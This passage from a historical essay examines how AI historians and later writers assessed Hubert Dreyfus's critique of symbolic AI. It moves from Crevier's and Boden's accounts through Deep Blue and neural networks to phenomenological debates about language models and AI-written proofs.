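Crevier readily conceded Dreyfus's point about the biological assumption but gave him little credit for it. He wrote that few researchers in the early 1970s still believed the brain works through on/off switches, and that "nobody argued against Dreyfus" about it. Dreyfus had presented the assumption in 1972 as one of the beliefs that kept AI researchers optimistic. If few of them held it by then, he was right about the brain but wrong that this belief sustained their optimism.

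Crevier conceded more on the psychological assumption. He wrote that AI researchers, who had believed in 1965 that the mind works by applying formal rules, "no longer made the psychological assumption". By 1993 that was true of many of them, but not all. Lenat planned to speed up Cyc's searches by finding out what additional knowledge people use, codifying it and adding it to the system, which makes sense only if people themselves think by applying stored knowledge. Newell and Simon had defended the assumption by arguing that nobody had a specific competing hypothesis. That defence became much weaker once connectionists had one, though this did not show that the assumption was false.

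The epistemological assumption mattered more, because symbolic AI could survive even if no other assumption held. The ontological assumption usually comes with it, since the rules need facts that a programmer can list one at a time. Cyc relied on both, and in 1993 nobody knew whether it would succeed. Crevier evidently didn't think Dreyfus had settled the question of machine common sense, because he expected computers to have it within about thirty years. He could have expected this while doubting that written rules would achieve it, but not while accepting Dreyfus's broad claim.

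AI carried on after dropping at least one of these assumptions. It seems never to have needed the biological one, but this doesn't show that it never needed the psychological one, because the research that continued was different. Some researchers who stopped believing that minds follow rules took up neural networks, abandoning the approach that Dreyfus had said would fail. Others kept writing rules for practical purposes and relied instead on the epistemological assumption, which he had attacked separately. His narrow claim therefore holds up well. But he had also told the field to look beyond digital computers, and the researchers who changed direction mostly kept using them.

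### Dreyfus's own assessment

Dreyfus had published his own verdict a year before Crevier's. He began the new introduction to his book by saying that it now offered a view of "a bygone period of history" rather than a controversial position in a live debate. He argued that symbolic AI had become what the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called a degenerating research programme. Such a programme starts with impressive results in a limited domain and expands, then meets important phenomena that its methods can't handle, and loses its followers once a better alternative appears.

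Dreyfus was more careful in the new introduction than in 1965. He wrote that the failure did not prove symbolic AI impossible, and that nobody had produced such a proof. He also described all his work since 1965 as an attempt to justify one intuition, which was only the narrow claim that the symbolic programme would eventually fail. By 1992 he was treating networks simulated on digital computers as a serious rival to symbolic AI, and he explained that a computer running such a simulation does not count as a physical symbol system. He had allowed for this in 1972, but readers who knew only the new introduction would not learn that he had once applied the limits to digital computers themselves.

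Dreyfus also admitted that he had come across as "dubious but ill-informed" in a television programme that set him against Lenat. He called an earlier suggestion of his and Stuart's, that the brain might store holograms of past situations, vague and implausible. In a note he withdrew an argument about neural networks that the two of them had published in 1988, saying that it begged the question. These admissions count against the claim in McCorduck's memoir that he could never say he was wrong.

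Dreyfus did not think neural networks had solved the problem, and he suspected that connectionism was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail". A network has to generalise from its examples, and it may do so in a way that no person would. He told a story, for which he gave no source, about an army network that learned to pick out photographs of tanks in a forest. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect shadows. He had a higher opinion of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error using a measure of its success, and called it a small step in the right direction. With this method, a backgammon program had reached the level of a good human tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself.

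Dreyfus nevertheless thought substantial progress toward brain-like AI was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future, for two practical reasons. Little was known about the brain, and computers had limited memory. Papert had warned him in 1968 against drawing conclusions from the size of existing machines. In 1992 Dreyfus at least presented the memory limit as practical, but he still expected it to last.

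### Whether AI researchers learned from him

McCorduck had written that Dreyfus contributed nothing to progress on the difficulties he identified. The best evidence against her is a speech Terry Winograd gave in December 1989. Winograd's program SHRDLU had been one of symbolic AI's successes, and he later became the first to teach Heidegger in his computer science courses. He said in the speech that MIT's AI laboratory had been openly hostile to Dreyfus's ideas for twenty years, but that some of its current work "seems to have been affected by Heidegger and Dreyfus".

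He was referring to Philip Agre and David Chapman, who had written two programs, Pengi and Sonja, that played computer games. A conventional program would build an internal model of the game, listing each object and its properties, and then search for a sequence of moves. Pengi and Sonja represented objects by their relation to the player's purpose at that moment. Chapman's example was "the-cup-I-am-drinking-from", which picks out a different cup depending on who is drinking and when. The programs then chose an action directly from the situation, without an internal model. Chapman explained that "the world is its own best representation", so an agent can usually just look at it.

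This is close to what Dreyfus had been saying about skilled activity, and he claimed that Agre and Chapman had adapted a thesis of his and Stuart's. The evidence is imperfect, since Winograd hedged, he was speaking at a conference on Heidegger, and Dreyfus is the one quoting him. But people at MIT sometimes called the approach "Heideggerian AI", and it would be a remarkable coincidence if researchers there had discovered Heidegger without any help from Dreyfus. McCorduck could not have known about this work in 1979, but it was about thirty years old when she called Dreyfus's contributions inconsequential in 2019.

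His influence was still small beside the changes Crevier was describing. Dreyfus himself wrote that connectionism took its inspiration from neuroscience, not philosophy. It went back to Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that neurons learn by strengthening the connections between them, and to Frank Rosenblatt, who built learning networks in the 1950s. When the movement revived, Dreyfus jokingly compared himself and Stuart to Charlie Chaplin's character in *Modern Times*, who did not start the revolutionaries' march but comes out of a manhole with a red flag just as they swarm past.

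John McCarthy, another founder of AI, made a similar point about common sense. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) called the brothers' history of the field "approximately correct" as far as it went, but noted that it omitted his 1958 proposal for programs with common sense. He had expected from the start that this work would be difficult. So at least one leading researcher had taken up the problem seven years before the alchemy report, which supports McCorduck's view that the field could find the problem without Dreyfus.

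Dreyfus also cited the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote in 1990 that worries like his had begun to take hold "here and there" among AI researchers. He took them to be describing his book as "predicting and reinforcing" the change of mood. The passage he quotes supports only the claim that the book predicted it. In the Churchlands' account, researchers came to share his worries as their own programs ran into trouble, with larger stores of knowledge making it harder to find what was relevant.

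### Crevier's forecast

Crevier predicted that computers would be able to reason at the level of common sense by about 2020. Dreyfus had just argued that AI researchers had to either put everything people understand into symbols or build a learning machine enough like a person to generalise as people do. He thought both were very unlikely to succeed.

The date was a good guess. By the early 2020s, language models could handle sentences like Lenat's about Mary and the dog. These models were neural networks running on digital computers, and they had learned from enormous quantities of text without anyone writing down the facts about dogs and windows.

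## Boden's account in 2006 and later judgements of the histories

Unlike McCorduck and Crevier, Margaret Boden was a philosopher. She had also trained in medicine and psychology, founded the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences at Sussex and published *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* in 1977. *Mind as Machine* (2006) is her history of cognitive science, which combines AI with psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy to explain the mind. The book runs to nearly 1,700 pages and discusses Dreyfus in two places, more than 500 pages apart. Müller (2008), in *Review of Margaret Boden, 'Mind as Machine'*, admired her learning but thought that neither she nor her publisher had considered who would read the book. He compared it to a jungle through which she leads the reader "on many crisscrossing little paths".

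### Where Boden placed Dreyfus

Boden's main account of Dreyfus begins on page 838, in a chapter called "Of Bombs and Bombshells". The chapter also covers military funding, Japan's ten-year project and the Lighthill report of 1973, after which the British government stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. Under the heading "Critics and Calumnies", she gives Dreyfus about twelve pages, roughly as many as Crevier did, though her pages are larger and denser. The longest subsection, "Scandal", takes up about five pages, while "After Alchemy" and "Dreyfus and connectionism" take up about two each. The word "calumnies", meaning slanders, could apply to either side, since Dreyfus had accused Simon of misleading the public and researchers had called Dreyfus dishonest.

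McCorduck had placed Dreyfus under "Resistance". Boden grouped him with other blows to the field, regardless of their source, and her next section turns to a critic from inside AI. This gives her readers less reason than McCorduck's to suspect that criticism of AI is a matter of temperament.

Boden kept most of the philosophy for page 1395, in a section on phenomenology subtitled "From Critique to Construction". Its first subsection is "Where Dreyfus was coming from", and the next is "Hands-on Heideggerians". Boden treated phenomenology, which Feigenbaum had called cotton candy, as a philosophy of mind that a historian of cognitive science has to cover and that people had used to build things. This arrangement gives Dreyfus's tradition some credit for constructive work but leaves open how much the builders owed to Dreyfus himself.

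In her first chapter Boden warned readers to "Beware of Whig history", which judges the past by how well it led to the present. Stories of vindication are especially prone to this. Dreyfus's arguments of 1965 have not changed, but his standing has varied with the success of the programs he criticised. Boden also titled one subsection "Has GOFAI failed?", using the philosopher John Haugeland's nickname for symbolic AI, "good old-fashioned AI". Dreyfus had treated symbolic AI as a thing of the past fourteen years earlier, but Boden still thought the question worth asking.

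Boden's own commitments made that question less threatening to her than it would have been to Simon. She held that the mind can be understood in computational terms, but she did not limit computation to the step-by-step digital kind that the mathematician Alan Turing had defined. Müller reports that she thought such a limit as unreasonable as "restricting 'physics' to the mathematics available to Galileo". A historian with this view can accept Dreyfus's narrow claim, that the symbolic programs of the 1960s would stall, without giving up the idea of the mind as a machine. Müller objected that the idea then means very little. One of Boden's proposals, that computation is whatever methods computer modellers use, seemed circular to him. In his view, calling the mind a computer is trivial if everything counts as a computer, and false if the word refers only to digital computation.

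### The 2007 symposium

In December 2007 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published a symposium on Boden's book. The same issue carried a long paper by Dreyfus, *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, which was not part of the symposium. The contents list on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, shows the linguist Noam Chomsky, the philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Jerry Feldman discussing Boden on pages 1094 to 1109 (*Artificial Intelligence, Volume 171*, 2007). Dreyfus's paper starts on page 1137, after reviews of books on fuzzy control, music and interactive fiction. Boden (2008) replied to three reviewers in *Odd man out*, and Dreyfus was not one of them.

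Chomsky (2007), one of the living people Boden wrote about, said in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine* that she had cast him as "the demon who almost destroyed the field". Boden called his piece unscholarly and defamatory, and said that Thagard and Feldman had engaged with the book seriously. The quarrel is about linguistics, so it is not evidence about her treatment of Dreyfus, but it is a reason not to assume that a philosopher writing thirty years after the events would judge them neutrally.

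### Why Heideggerian AI failed

Dreyfus's 2007 paper was about the researchers who had taken his side. He began with the frame problem, which is how a program can work out which of its stored facts a change in the world affects without checking all of them. Programmers of the 1960s and early 1970s avoided the problem by using micro-worlds, artificial situations in which they decided beforehand which few features could matter. They expected to extend these methods to ordinary life, but Dreyfus said that none of them had succeeded.

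Dreyfus then argued that the Heideggerian alternatives had sidestepped the problem too. Brooks's robots responded directly to the world, but only to a fixed set of features chosen by their designers. In Agre and Chapman's game-playing program Pengi, objects mattered only for the player's purposes, in keeping with Heidegger, but the programmers had fixed those purposes in advance. The program could not learn that something had acquired a new significance. The philosopher Michael Wheeler had declared that a Heideggerian cognitive science was already emerging in laboratories. Dreyfus answered that Wheeler still relied on internal representations, though modest ones tied to action, and so needed a way to pick out the relevant ones.

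Dreyfus thought the neuroscientist Walter Freeman had a better model. Freeman studied how rabbits recognise smells. In his model, the smell of a carrot pushes the activity of a whole region of the rabbit's brain into a pattern that earlier encounters have shaped. The rabbit does not compare the smell with a stored record of carrots, and each new experience alters the other patterns as well. The smell's meaning for the rabbit is therefore part of the response from the start. But Dreyfus added that a machine built on this model would find the same things relevant as people do only if it had a body, needs, pleasures and a culture much like ours, and he thought nobody was likely to build one.

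The paper weakens the case for Dreyfus's influence in one respect, because he now counted Pengi, the best evidence that AI researchers learned from him, as a failure. Around this time he was also saying that he had won and that his opponents had given up. This was fair about the symbolic programs of the 1960s but premature about AI as a whole, because by then he was also predicting that machines would not get a human sense of relevance without something like a human body.

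### Going back to the 1965 report

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong and two colleagues examined the alchemy report in a study of famous AI predictions. They regarded Dreyfus as an intelligent outsider with no expertise in AI, which made his accuracy more impressive to them. They thought he had correctly identified a pattern of early success, large claims and disappointment, and had been right about ambiguity and context for the right reasons. They faulted him for taking his predictions to extremes, above all in suggesting that AI was close to its limit. They also gave little weight to his later explanations of what he had meant, which is sensible when scoring forecasts because almost any forecaster can interpret a prediction more favourably afterwards.

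In a review of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) compared the histories directly and found that they conflicted. McCorduck had left him with the impression that Dreyfus argued badly, knew little about AI and deserved to be ignored. Crevier, Armstrong's group and another historian, Harvey Newquist, suggested that Dreyfus had been right on many counts, despite some overstatement and an unhelpful tone. Muehlhauser had thought McCorduck's side would prove correct, because he expected little from a philosopher steeped in Heidegger. He changed his mind after reading the alchemy report, whose criticisms of 1960s AI he found "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and he warned readers not to rely on secondary sources.

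Muehlhauser's initial expectation makes this good evidence, and he did not favour every critic. He gave up on Mortimer Taube, whom McCorduck had classed as the first extremist, after four chapters. Taube argued that a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel rules out machine intelligence, and Muehlhauser could not see why it would not also rule out intelligent brains. But he read Dreyfus with fifty years of hindsight, and he admitted that he might have deferred to the experts if he had read him in 1965.

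Muehlhauser's impression of McCorduck is harsher than her 1979 chapter deserves, since she stated Dreyfus's position accurately. He had read the 2004 edition, for which she had to remove her quotations from Dreyfus's book, and their absence may partly explain his harsher view.

Muehlhauser's most important suggestion concerns Dreyfus's broad claim that no digital computer could be intelligent in the way people are. He thought Dreyfus was careless with words, and often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running symbolic programs. If so, the broad claim was only ever the narrow claim about such programs. Dreyfus's report partly supports this reading, for example where it states that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem if the data and the rules are explicit. But the reading is hard to reconcile with the end of the report, where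 Dreyfus recommended non-digital machines, since he would not have told researchers to change the hardware if he had only wanted better programs.

Dreyfus cited Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as an ally. In remarks from 1961 that Muehlhauser reprints, Shannon said that translation and pattern recognition "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". In such a machine, groups of components would work together, and no single component would have a simple, easily described job. Shannon also said that an ordinary computer with enough memory could imitate the brain exactly if someone could describe the brain in full detail. Modern neural networks fit his description of the new machine fairly well, except that they are programs on digital computers, a possibility that Shannon had allowed for and Dreyfus had mostly argued against.

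Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig restricted the critique differently. In their textbook they said that Dreyfus's arguments worked only against symbolic programs, and specifically against logical rules without learning, but not that he had meant only those programs. They then answered the objections that he and his brother had raised to neural networks in the 1980s. The brothers had said, for instance, that a network cannot generalise well without background knowledge and needs a human trainer to supply the right answers. Russell and Norvig replied that researchers had methods for building prior knowledge into learning and for learning without a trainer. They agreed that Dreyfus had picked out important problems, and took the field's work on them as evidence of progress in AI. This judgement is more generous than McCorduck's "inconsequential", though they did not say that the field got the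 problems from him.

### A possibility Dreyfus left out

In *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, Wayne Martin and Deidre Williams (2025) of the University of Essex checked what both sides had said about the chess story. In 1997, the day after Deep Blue defeated Kasparov, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said on television that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could play chess. Dreyfus replied that he had said from the beginning that a computer could, in principle, play at world-champion level. The 1965 report supports him on what was possible in principle, but he did not mention that it also listed chess among "uncomputable games", meaning ones that no computer could master in practice.

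Martin and Williams reconstruct Dreyfus's reasons as a process of elimination. A program might trace every possible line of play, but Shannon had estimated that there are at least 10<sup>120</sup> possible chess games. Or there might be a mathematical shortcut, as there is in nim, where players take turns removing matches from one of several rows and whoever takes the last match wins. A nim player can write the number of matches in each row in binary and add the columns without carrying. A player who leaves a sum of zero after every turn is certain to win. With rows of 3, 4 and 5, the numbers are 011, 100 and 101 and the sum is 010, and taking two matches from the row of three makes it zero. No one knew of such a shortcut for chess. That left heuristics, such as the advice to put rooks on open files. Dreyfus argued that experts know when to ignore such rules and cannot write this knowledge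 down.

According to Martin and Williams, he overlooked a fourth way. Deep Blue stored 700,000 games by grandmasters. When a position in its match had occurred in those games, it looked up which moves the grandmasters had played, how often they had played them and how the games had ended, and it gave a bonus to the moves with the best record. Sometimes it played such a move without searching. The games reflected the experts' unstated skill, so the programmers could use that skill without asking any expert to state rules.

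This explains how Dreyfus could have been right about people and wrong about machines. But it explains only part of Deep Blue's victory, because the stored games were no help once play reached a new position. From then on the computer relied on search and on its programmers' criteria for judging positions. Dreyfus had thought those methods would fail, but they worked better than he expected.

The idea fits language models better, because they learn from an enormous record of what people have written, and no one has to state the rules the writers followed. Martin and Williams conclude that Dreyfus would have had to revise his critique to allow for this. They call the combination of human records, human users and a machine an "extended-mind cyborg", and they think it misleading to credit the machine alone. Their view is reasonable for the systems they discuss, but it cannot be a general account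 of machine learning, because the backgammon program that Dreyfus praised in 1992 had improved by playing against itself, without using any human games.

### What phenomenologists say about language models

Recent writers disagree about which of Dreyfus's claims language models test. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) gives the narrow reading, presenting the frame problem as Dreyfus's evidence for the limits of rule-based systems, because fixed rules cannot capture all of the changing context in which people think. On this reading, the success of systems that learn is not evidence against him.

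*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reads Dreyfus more broadly, as finding the same fault in symbolic AI and connectionism, that both neglected our awareness of being in a world. The paper applies this to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently, and attributes it to the structure of systems that relate words to one another but have no world for the words to be about. This is a fair extension of Dreyfus's views, since he had doubts about connectionism, though he had more hope for networks than for rules.

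*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) concedes the most, granting that deep learning "escapes the rule-based trap Dreyfus identified" and that transformers, the networks behind language models, appear to have solved his mechanical problem. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and multiplies these lists together to calculate how relevant the other words in a passage are to it. The paper objects that the machine calculates relevance without anything mattering to it. It argues that such systems can handle uncertainty, which probabilities can express, but not ambiguity, which requires judgement and a stake in the outcome.

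In 1965 Dreyfus meant something more practical by tolerating ambiguity. A person who hears "stand near me" and goes to the right spot has dealt with the ambiguity, and an observer can check where they stand. By the 2026 paper's standard, a machine could respond correctly every time and still fail, because it does not care. This may be true, but it is a claim about what machines are, which no list of their successes or failures could settle.

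### The theorem Simon expected

Simon had expected a computer to prove an important new theorem by 1967, but he was wrong about the date. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described two AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, one released by Anthropic and the other by OpenAI, in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem is an algebraic relative of the famous P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. It means that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, cannot be computed efficiently by adding and multiplying. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. A year earlier, Martin and Williams had reported that deductive logic did not seem to be ChatGPT's greatest strength.

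These proofs do not contradict Dreyfus's narrow claim. Lean is a symbolic program in the old sense, since it applies explicit rules to symbols, but networks that learn from examples found the proofs. Simon had expected heuristic programs to find them, and Dreyfus correctly predicted that progress with those programs would stall.

The broad claim is much harder to defend. In 1965 Dreyfus grouped theorems that no mechanical procedure can prove with chess, as tasks with exact rules where people need intuition as well as calculation. He put everyday language in a harder class still. Digital computers have now succeeded at tasks in both classes. Martin and Williams might answer that the machines draw on human know-how, and the machines did learn from human mathematics. But no one had written a proof of VP ≠ VNP for them to copy, and human mathematicians also learn from other people's work.

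Dreyfus's defenders can still say that the machines do not understand what they prove. Dreyfus said this too, but in 1965 he used it to explain why programs were failing at chess and translation, and he cited those failures as evidence for it. Anyone defending the broad claim now needs other evidence.
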